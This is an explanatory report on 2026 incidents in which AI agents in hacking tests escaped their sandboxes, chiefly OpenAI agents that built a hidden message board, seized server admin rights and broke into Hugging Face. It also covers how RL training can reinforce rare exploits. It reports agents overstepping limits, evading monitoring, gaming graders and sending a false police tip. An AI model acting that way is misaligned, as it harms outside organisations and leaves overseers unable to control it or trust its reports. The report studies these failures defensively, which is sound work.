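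Of the 122 runs, 10 went out of bounds: 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, 1 of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and the single GPT-5.6 Sol run accounted for the other two. Because the results varied so much by model, 10 in 122 shouldn't be read as the rate at which AI agents in general attack strangers. The runs also weren't fully independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. An investigator who looked at only one of those later runs would have missed where the accounts came from.

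AISI had switched off the AI developers' filters against hacking and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the result unsurprising given those two choices. Willison (2026) also quotes AISI's technical report, which leaves open how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reproduces a passage of reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably real. The agent still seems to have decided that the targeted developers were part of the exercise.

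### Meta and Moonshot

Much less is public about the other two cases. On 5 August, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that one of the company's Muse Spark models had hacked into another company during a cybersecurity test. In the statement that Willison quotes, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had accidentally given the model internet access, and said the model had then exploited a vulnerability in the other company's service. The News cites a report by The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also altered the company's internal systems. Meta did not say in the quoted statement who noticed the breach or how. Two days later, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive that the disclosure raised fundamental questions about the company's containment and its real-time detection of anomalies.

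The research firm Frontier Security, not the model's Chinese developer Moonshot, brought the case of Kimi K3 to light. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026) describes the firm's finding as an escape from a testing environment that AISI had developed. The escape was modest compared with the other cases. Forkast reports that Kimi K3 found it could reach GitHub, downloaded the public files of the test it was taking and read the answers. It did not try to break into anything. This was reward hacking through an unintended network connection. It belongs with the intrusions mainly because an investigator would start from the same sign, a sandbox contacting an address it should not have been able to reach.

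Frontier had not meant to allow internet access. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the makers of the sandbox tool replied that users are responsible for configuring it and that guidance was available. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed both the sandbox for having a leak and Kimi for taking advantage of it.

### Was a misconfigured test always to blame?

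Faults in the evaluation supply chain may explain some of these incidents, but not all of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that one supplier built the environments in all four Anthropic incidents, and concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain rather than in four separate model failures. Meta's case lends this some support. Irregular told Reuters that it was exactly the same environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

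| Case | Setting | How the agent got outside access | First known sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Training | Unclear; the sandboxes had rules for outbound traffic | Firewall alerts |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests supplied by Irregular | Misconfiguration | Anthropic's review of old transcripts |
| AISI | Hacking tests | AISI allowed it on purpose | Security alert about Tor traffic |
| Meta | Hacking test involving Irregular | Misconfiguration | Not given in Meta's quoted statement |
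| Kimi K3 | Test by Frontier Security | Unintended opening; the parties dispute who was responsible | Reported by Frontier Security |

AISI's network settings worked as intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's accidental internet access with AISI's deliberate choice to allow it. However, in a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. ROME was in training, not in a test, and its team initially considered a wrong network setting as one possible explanation. OpenAI's agents used a zero-day to escape their test environment.

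A later disclosure by Anthropic does not fit the claim any better. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that some of the company's evaluations sent agents to live websites as part of the task. One model, asked to carry out example tasks on random pages, submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, who flagged it as spam. Another found access tokens on a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly. Anthropic has since dropped some of these evaluations and moved or rebuilt others so that they no longer reach live sites.

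A misconfiguration, even an undisputed one, explains only how the agent could reach the outside system. Anthropic's three July incidents all began with the same false assurance that there was no internet access, yet Opus 4.7 continued attacking a company it knew to be real, while the research model stopped. Three incidents with different targets are too few to rank the models, and when Anthropic replayed parts of the research model's run, that model usually continued the attack. The incidents do show that a misconfiguration and the model's own behaviour can both be causes of the same alert. A company that stops investigating once it has fixed the bad setting won't learn whether the model would exploit another one.

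## What OpenAI's research and security staff knew before and during the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's security team closed a software flaw that agents taking a hacking test had used to gain control of an internal server. The company restarted its tests, but within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet, and four days after the restart they broke into Hugging Face. One team at OpenAI had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents were reaching the internet against the rules. The people who led the July repair did not know the message board existed.

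Most of the public evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and a shorter post it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but the agreed scope did not include OpenAI's own response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had published none of its employees' reasoning. The technical report gives the time of many events to the minute but seldom explains why OpenAI made a decision.

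### Notes on a package server

OpenAI's package mirror ran on Artifactory, a program made by JFrog. Agents could write files to it, and the earliest agent-written file that OpenAI later found was from 20 April.

On 8 May an agent in a training run was given a spreadsheet task that referred to several files on Google Drive. The agent could not open them because it had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch outside material, but left a file on the server in the process. Four days later another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

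Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. They could read and leave notes using the shared login for installing packages, so they did not have to break into anything.

By 26 May agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information in the notes. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not identified the team, and its report does not record how the team classified what it saw or whom it told. Metz and Stone wrote in the Bloomberg article *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI knew as early as late May that its models were using a software flaw to reach the internet. One team knew, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone with the power to change the server or stop the training did.

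On the same day, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, agents in a separate OpenAI research project used six of other people's publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and run a small relay program on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the intrusion.

Training continued, and *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of another run to 11 June, based on the video of a talk OpenAI gave in August. The model trained in this run was the internal research model that later drove most of the intrusion, which OpenAI calls IM1 and METR calls HPIM. It was meant to be highly persistent, and it had access to Artifactory, where it could read what earlier models had left. Its training rewarded some attempts that exploited openings of this kind, which may have made it more likely to look for them.

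Months before the intrusion, two employees emailed executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, a New York Times article by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman based partly on those messages. The executives answered that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. In DT Next's reprint of the article, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a company spokesperson said that OpenAI took all security concerns seriously but needed to move faster. Nothing published so far suggests that the two employees knew about the notes on Artifactory, but the July agents later operated within the gap in monitoring that the employees had reported.

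### The alert of 27 June

On the evening of 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test used a second flaw to give themselves administrator rights on Artifactory. They then created their own accounts. The next day, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries the same kind of connection on one machine after another.

Responders linked the traffic to an ExploitGym evaluation. They found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

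The responders did well to find the right cause and to describe the message board correctly more than three weeks before the company understood what it meant. Their next step was weaker, perhaps because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so tracing an alarm to one can feel like the end of the inquiry. This explanation is only a guess, because OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons.

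The test did not permit what the responders had found. METR reports that each agent was instructed to attack its target through one specified vulnerability, and that the agents were meant to be isolated from one another. METR examined the July runs, but the June evaluation used the same test. A researcher who knew ExploitGym would probably have recognised that neither the port sweep nor the message board was allowed.

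It is also unclear who made the decision. OpenAI says the on-call staff "advised", which implies that someone else received the advice. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the on-call staff made the decision themselves.

The responders apparently did not notice that agents had held administrator rights since the previous evening. OpenAI first reports finding evidence of this on 5 July. In the meantime, the agents installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. They also kept sharing commands, results and credentials through the notes.

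### Repair and restart

Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and made the server unavailable. On 5 July the responders restoring it found an account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised, along with the add-ons and several changed settings. They concluded that someone had taken administrator-level control of the server, so they opened a security incident.

The security team took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running early on 6 July, less than six hours after the incident opened, by OpenAI's account. The team had removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the route to administrator rights, and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. According to METR, OpenAI paused a number of evaluations during this work. The rebuild erased the notes as a side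 effect.

The team identified the flaw, fixed it and told the supplier within about a day, which was a competent response to a compromised server. On 7 July OpenAI approved restarting its experiments.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response were not aware at this point of the message board or of the significance of the agents' communication. Its responders had identified the board eight days before the incident opened, on the same server and in the same kind of evaluation. The company has not explained why that finding did not reach those leaders.

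### The intrusion

After the restart, researchers launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, many with enough budget to run for days. The earliest transcripts that METR examined begin at around 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, an agent opened the public bug-tracking page of an open-source project, so agents were back on the internet by then.

On 8 July, agents also found a new way to leave each other notes. One agent discovered that it could create folders in one part of the server. By that evening, about seven hours later, it had concluded that its task was impossible, and it used a folder name to ask other agents for ideas. That part of the server became the main message board. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

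On 9 July an agent broke out of its sandbox and tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent went out through Artifactory instead. The same day, agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, which gave them a base outside OpenAI's network. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

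The break-in began early on 11 July, when an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers disclose some of their credentials. That afternoon, another agent ran its first command on one of those servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from a single foothold to administrative access across several groups of machines. They ran code in 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, downloaded four private code repositories and read some private datasets.

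METR and Redwood estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of the internal research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions. That number includes only what the intruder did to Hugging Face and left traces of, whereas METR's numbers come from OpenAI's records of agents talking to each other. Both are probably somewhat low. METR thinks its transcripts cover a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. It also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to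 read them, and it found that the model made errors.

Hugging Face inferred from its records that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

OpenAI reports no alert during the intrusion and no staff member who noticed it at the time. The company had not applied its reasoning monitoring to these evaluations. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and alerted the FBI (*OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say*, 2026). According to further Reuters reporting summarised in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, OpenAI ran many evaluations at once, and staff sometimes struggled to keep up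 with the data.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including those coordinating the attack. METR thinks an external process killed them, because they had shown no sign of expecting their budgets to run out together. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI ended those runs because of the intrusion, which OpenAI says it detected a week later. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. It also contacted Modal to close off the application they had been using.

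### Two investigations meet

Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents that worked through many short-lived sandboxes and was apparently built on software for security research. The company did not know which model the system used or who was running it. It treated the attack as a crime, and had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the case to law enforcement.

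On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual requests to the company's identity systems, which control access. The requests came from accounts associated with Artifactory and were part of a further attack, this time on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Agents running a different unreleased model had found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to make themselves administrators again. The alert eventually exposed the break-in at Hugging Face, although OpenAI states that attacks on its own systems played no part in the events that led to it.

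Responders connected the alert to ExploitGym, as their colleagues had done on 27 June. This time they stopped the evaluation, starting at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. By then agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and had taken control of at least one underlying machine.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages. They had also traced some of the agents' files to an account on an outside storage service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time to have the credentials revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had taken them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory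 server.

OpenAI learned that it was the source of the attack while trying to warn Hugging Face. Each company had part of the evidence, and Hugging Face's part included a server name that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI's account does not give the date when Hugging Face first noticed the name.

In its first statement, published on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the alert of 19 July, but the statement did not mention the sighting in May, the alert of 27 June or the incident of 5 July. OpenAI called its findings preliminary, and there is no public evidence of whether the people who wrote the statement knew about the earlier events.

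OpenAI made the origins in May public on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave the details there, at the organisers' invitation, instead of in a written report. The report of 26 August added that a team had seen some of the behaviour in May and that on-call staff had let the evaluation continue in June.

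OpenAI took longer to stop the models than to find them. It reported that it had shut down all work with the internal research model's family by 23 July, and it ended all training and use of the model itself on 25 July. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

### Where a joint view could have changed the decision

On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post that they "should have". Which wording is right depends on what staff could reasonably have concluded at the time, without knowing about the Hugging Face intrusion. For each of four decisions, the table compares what the people involved knew with what others at OpenAI knew or its systems had recorded.

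| Decision | Known to those who decided | Known or recorded elsewhere at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to 11 June: training continues and a new run begins | Not public | A team had seen an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June: the evaluation continues | Agents were using the server as a message board and to reach other machines | The May sighting; agents' administrator rights on the server |
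| 7 July: evaluations restart | Agents had taken control of the server through a flaw, since closed | The May sighting; the June finding; the agents' transcripts; the old server's stored files |
| 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | AI agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's own agents had been reaching Hugging Face through Artifactory |

In late May, security staff would have had reason to act because a flaw in a shared service was letting isolated machines reach the internet. Researchers would also have had reason to act, because agents that were supposed to work alone were passing each other information, so their scores no longer measured what each could do by itself. Either group could have argued for repairing the server before training of the persistent model began on 11 June. The repair would at least have kept that model away from the notes and the known route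 to the internet. The model might still have found its own openings, since agents built a new message board within two days of the restart in July.

On 27 June the on-call staff could have asked whoever ran the test whether agents were allowed to scan the network and talk to each other. The answer to both questions should have been no. Stopping the evaluation then would have cut short a week of activity on the server and might have avoided the outage. It would not by itself have protected Hugging Face, because the attack came from new runs that OpenAI launched after 7 July. To prevent the attack, somebody would also have had to change the conditions of the next run.

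A joint view was most likely to change the decision to restart. The leaders who handled the July incident knew about one flaw and could see that their team had fixed it. If they had also had the May and June findings, they would have known that agents had found at least three separate uses for the same server in two months: leaving notes, reaching the internet and becoming administrators. They would then have had much more reason to expect a fourth. The sensible question would have been whether the agents would keep looking, which a researcher was better placed to answer than a security engineer.

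Researchers also had a clue about which agents would look hardest. The agents that started the trouble in May had been stuck on tasks that lacked a necessary file. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the experts who built ExploitGym had suspected some of its tasks were impossible, so it was likely to produce the same situation on a larger scale. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the list of these unsolved tasks already existed on 7 July. After the intrusion, OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were on that list.

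The agents' transcripts also contained evidence of the message board. In one, which OpenAI later supplied at METR's request, the agent that OpenAI believes first gained administrator rights in June finds other agents' messages and remarks that they are trying to help one another. On 5 July the security team was investigating an administrator account that agents had created. If it had asked for the transcripts behind that account, it might have learned about the board without anyone passing on the June finding. However, finding the right transcript among thousands would have taken time, and OpenAI has not said when it did so.

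OpenAI could also have restarted the runs in other ways. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym entirely, initially denied its research sandboxes all outbound network access, and cut them off from Artifactory. Any of these steps on 7 July would have obstructed the agents' route, but would also have delayed research or broken tasks that needed packages. OpenAI could have taken the smaller step of turning on reasoning monitoring for the restarted runs. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The monitors it had in early July might not have done as well, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

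It is much less certain that the leaders would have chosen any of these options. An anonymous employee told TIME, as quoted by The Decoder, that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes. If escapes were familiar, repairing the server and restarting was the usual procedure, and a fuller account of May and June might have seemed routine. OpenAI was also under pressure to finish its tests. But nobody needed to predict an attack on another company to pass on the June finding, which was a fact the responders had already established about the server under repair.

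By 17 July the break-in was over, so combining what research and security staff knew could only have shortened the search for its source. Hugging Face had described a swarm of AI agents in short-lived sandboxes, equipped for security research. OpenAI was running a very similar test, which it had restarted ten days earlier after agents took over a server. Many other organisations test or use AI agents for hacking, so the resemblance didn't prove that OpenAI's agents were responsible, but it was reason enough to search Artifactory's outgoing traffic for Hugging Face's address. If OpenAI had done so that day and found the requests, it could have told Hugging Face three days sooner and perhaps stopped the evaluation before agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

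## How a security hole becomes a learned habit

OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July but did not change its internal research model, which had done part of its training while the old server was open. The model's agents soon set up a new message board.

On most systems, security staff can finish a repair by closing the hole, replacing the passwords and removing whatever the intruder left behind. A training cluster may need more, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely in future. If an agent earns a high score by going through a hole, training reinforces what the agent did on the way, including searching for the hole. Closing the hole later does not undo that training. A company that leaves such a hole open may therefore teach its model to look for more.

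### From a broken task to a reward

The process often starts with a task that the agent cannot complete in the intended way. In an example OpenAI gives from training, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser had far more privileges than the task required. The agent used them to take full control of the machine, then changed the time directly. The attempt earned a reward, which made the model more likely to explore and use spare privileges the next time it got stuck.

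In another training task, an agent had to re-create a software library by comparing its program's output with that of a hidden original. It reached the original through a flaw in the testing interface and copied it. In the reasoning that OpenAI published, the agent briefly considered whether this was allowed, then decided that it just needed to solve the task. The copy matched perfectly, so this attempt also earned a reward.

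OpenAI tries to repair broken training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the size of its runs make it hard to ensure that every task has a proper solution. It found that agents probed their environment most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or faulty. An outage on a package mirror could make many fair tasks impossible to solve properly for a few hours, and only attempts that got around the outage would score.

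*Avalon-M1* gives an idea of how many faults a large collection of tasks can contain. Its developer, General Reasoning, trained the model in 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own tools and grader. During the run, the team made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. Sixty of those 114 had been returning some form of the reference answer to the model, for instance in an error message. Thirty-four environments, some of which may also be among the 60, had wrongly graded or broken tasks, including some that no agent could pass. The team had already audited the environments when it first discovered many of these faults by watching what its agents did.

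### Why one success can carry so much weight

In a common training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares their scores. Each attempt receives an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) gives the formula:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores + a tiny constant)

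The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary, and the constant prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the attempt's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not published the algorithm it used. Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts at a task that is impossible within its bounds. In 63 of them it stays within bounds and scores 0. In the other, it leaves its bounds, finds the answer and scores 1. The average score is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The successful attempt therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.016) ÷ 0.124, which is about +7.9. Each failure gets about −0.13.

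| Attempts out of 64 that score 1 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +7.9 | −0.13 |
| 8 | +2.6 | −0.38 |
| 32 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 64 | 0 | none to discourage |

If no attempt finds a way out, all the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. *PearlVLA* (2026), which applies the same kind of scoring to a robot-control model, confirms that a group with identical rewards has zero advantages. Training then discourages a break-in that fails to raise the score no more than it discourages an honest attempt.

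On a fair task that half the attempts solve, each success gets an advantage of +1, so the lone break-in is reinforced nearly eight times as strongly as any one of them. The fair task still has more influence in total because it has 32 successes. Real systems also usually limit how far one update can move the model. A single lucky break-in is therefore unlikely to change a model much, but the impossible task has no honest successes to counteract it. If cheating spreads until every attempt succeeds, the advantage falls to zero, and nothing in the scores then discourages cheating.

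In some of the 63 failures, the agent may have correctly reported that the task was impossible. That report would get the same −0.13 as a nonsense submission, so training would slightly discourage honest reports.

Agents can learn to exploit even a hole that is hard to find. Suppose each attempt at an impossible task has one chance in 1,000 of exploiting the hole. A group of 64 attempts then has about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one exploit. Across 1,000 such tasks, around 62 groups would include an exploit and give it a large advantage. An engineer who considered only the chance of a single agent finding the hole could easily conclude that it was safe to leave for later.

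### What OpenAI found in its old training runs

After the intrusion, OpenAI used automated monitors to search millions of past attempts for misconduct. In a training run that had contributed to the internal research model, it found that as training went on, agents increasingly probed their environment and infrastructure in ways that were off limits. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

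OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of legitimate training. In some tasks it gives models a tool for working with other agents, and models that use it well tend to score better. Agents without the tool sometimes left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid for themselves. Other agents found the notes, which showed that they were not alone in the system, and began to collaborate. In some cases, training then reinforced this behaviour. So a model can learn to misuse a shared server even from solvable tasks, if collaboration is rewarded in other tasks.

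The two rewarded break-ins are the strongest part of this evidence because they show that OpenAI's graders rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour, though not what effect those rewards had. The rising rates could mean that the model learned from such rewards, but they could also have other causes. A model usually becomes more capable during training, so it may get better at probing, and work for longer, even if nothing rewards the probing itself. The clearest test would be to train a second copy of the model with the openings closed and compare the two. OpenAI reports no such experiment and says only that the reinforcement "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour.

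OpenAI also ran the search itself and chose which run to present. It had tuned its monitors to recognise the kinds of conduct it already knew about from July, which helps them find more such cases but leaves them poor at finding kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to look for. METR could not check the training evidence, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. It could not run the internal research model either, and OpenAI removed some details of that model's training from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

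Most of the cheating OpenAI found was much less serious than a break-in. Usually an agent had looked up an answer on a public website or in a program's version history.

### Impossible tasks and persistent agents

ExploitGym was an evaluation, so the attempts in July did not update the model, but the test gave an already persistent model many tasks it could not solve. Tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up only 22 per cent of the test but dominated the message board, where such a task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as any other.

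Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the message board. Since OpenAI set the budgets, the extra effort itself probably made a difference. But an agent that works longer has more time both to come across the board and to run out of legitimate ideas, and the participation rates don't show how much each contributed.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be attacked through the specified vulnerability, according to METR, which is more than 22 per cent. One possible explanation is that models passed some of the impossible tasks by another route, since OpenAI's version of the grader did not check which vulnerability an agent had used. In training, a grader like that would reward an agent every time it succeeded by the wrong route.

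Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the expected answers, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read the test's published description and believed that the grader would also check their method. They then attacked Hugging Face, largely to learn how to fool that check. OpenAI did not use such a check, and the attack did not raise their score.

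METR also found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own attempts, because the results would help other agents. A model trained only to raise its score on each attempt should avoid such experiments. Training in collaboration may better explain this behavior, though METR did not investigate that possibility. Rewarded break-ins therefore explain at most part of what happened in July.

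*ImpossibleBench* (2025) studies impossible tasks under more controlled conditions, altering coding tasks so that an agent can pass the tests only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to other fields, including mathematical research and office work, by pairing difficult tasks with a chance to cheat.

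Agents also cheat when they have an honest way to do the task. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and tested seven agents. The share of submissions judged to be cheating ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate was lowest, at 16.3 per cent, for the type of task whose data contained no genuine pattern. Agents often read the hidden answers there too, but the judges did not count this as cheating unless it affected the final submission. Removing every impossible task would therefore not be enough to prevent cheating if easy shortcuts remained.

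A model's internal activity may show when it is about to cheat. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories, none of which mentioned hacking, to find a pattern of activity that represents a task going badly. In three models, the pattern grew stronger as failures accumulated, and on impossible or difficult coding tasks it grew stronger over the steps before an agent cheated. Reducing it moderately made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less, but reducing it further made the agent mistake failing tests for passing ones. Monitoring the pattern might give staff an early warning, but suppressing it could leave an agent unable to tell that it has a problem.

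### Does the habit spread to other misconduct?

If a model has learned to break out of its sandbox, its developer needs to know whether it has also become more willing to deceive people or sabotage their work. Jose and Stastny tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated on almost every attempt by the end.

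The researchers then put the model in situations unrelated to coding. In one, it could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for monitoring it. In another, it could frame a colleague for a financial violation and gain a larger role. Across a range of such tests, misconduct rose at about the time the model began to cheat on its coding problems. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and it was also much less common when the model trained on a repaired version of the problems. These results are a fairly direct reason to close holes before training starts, although the experiment used one model, a small set of problems and explicit hints.

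Other studies have found that one form of cheating can encourage another. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming coding tasks from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, suggests that models learn a general tendency to pursue whatever an imperfect grader rewards. That is a plausible reading of these results, but they do not show that the tendency extends to sabotage, which is very different from flattery.

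A model that learns to cheat in training does not always misbehave in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned reward hacking also sabotaged oversight more often than a comparison model. But a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking scored 0 per cent on the main test of misalignment. The *Avalon-M1* agents found many ways to cheat during training, yet throughout the run they refused almost every harmful action in their safety tests, and none joined a simulated cyberattack.

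The models' reports of misconduct to human overseers fell persistently in two of the three scenarios that General Reasoning tested. The company suspects this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but its experiments did not isolate the cause. If the company is right, a model may lose a useful safety habit even though nothing in training rewarded harm.

One proposed remedy is inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models trained this way still cheated, but their wider misconduct stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another team tried the method and found no measurable benefit. Even where it works, it solves only part of a security team's problem, because a model may be no more dishonest than before but still know how to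 leave its sandbox.

Jose and Stastny also tried to prepare a model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Interviewing a model about its values is therefore an unreliable way to find out how training has changed it.

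### Cleaning up more than the server

The usual fix for a security hole is to block the known route, but *Avalon-M1* reports that this often moves the cheating elsewhere. In one set of coding tasks, agents had found the solutions in the program's version history. After the developers removed that history, agents instead fetched the code or the solution from GitHub in 24 of the 66 attempts in one audit. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, against 0.05 for the rest, which gave training a strong signal to reinforce the fetching.

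The team could not cut off the network because the tasks needed packages. Instead, it wrote rules for each task that allowed ordinary downloads but blocked downloads of the task's own code, including copies in package registries. It enforced these rules from outside the sandbox, where the agent could not change them. In 25 environments, some agents probed the training platform itself, but the team found no case in which one obtained a password or other credential.

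OpenAI's repair on 5 and 6 July followed the same pattern. It blocked known routes, and agents soon found others. The habit may have come from the model's training, but a model with no such history might have made the same discovery, because the agents were again working on impossible tasks and still had access to a shared server. METR's account of how the new board began is consistent with both explanations. The agent that started it had no old notes to copy and did not know about a board that other agents had started earlier that day, so it worked out for itself how to use folder names. If its training helped, it did so through the model's weights.

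Rebuilding a server cannot remove anything stored in a model's weights, so the uncertainty is a reason to treat the weights as suspect. OpenAI eventually treated them that way. It shut down the internal research model and stopped all training and use of models derived from it. It also moved saved versions of the model family into restricted storage, deleted the copies researchers had been using and began changing the encryption keys. These measures keep the model out of use but do not correct what it learned.

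A company can recover from an ordinary break-in by restoring its systems from a backup made before the intruder arrived. The equivalent for a model is a checkpoint, a version saved partway through training. Researchers would need one from before the first rewarded use of the hole, and they would lose all later training. They can choose the right checkpoint only if security investigators establish when agents first used the hole. At OpenAI, the first use came well before the July alert.

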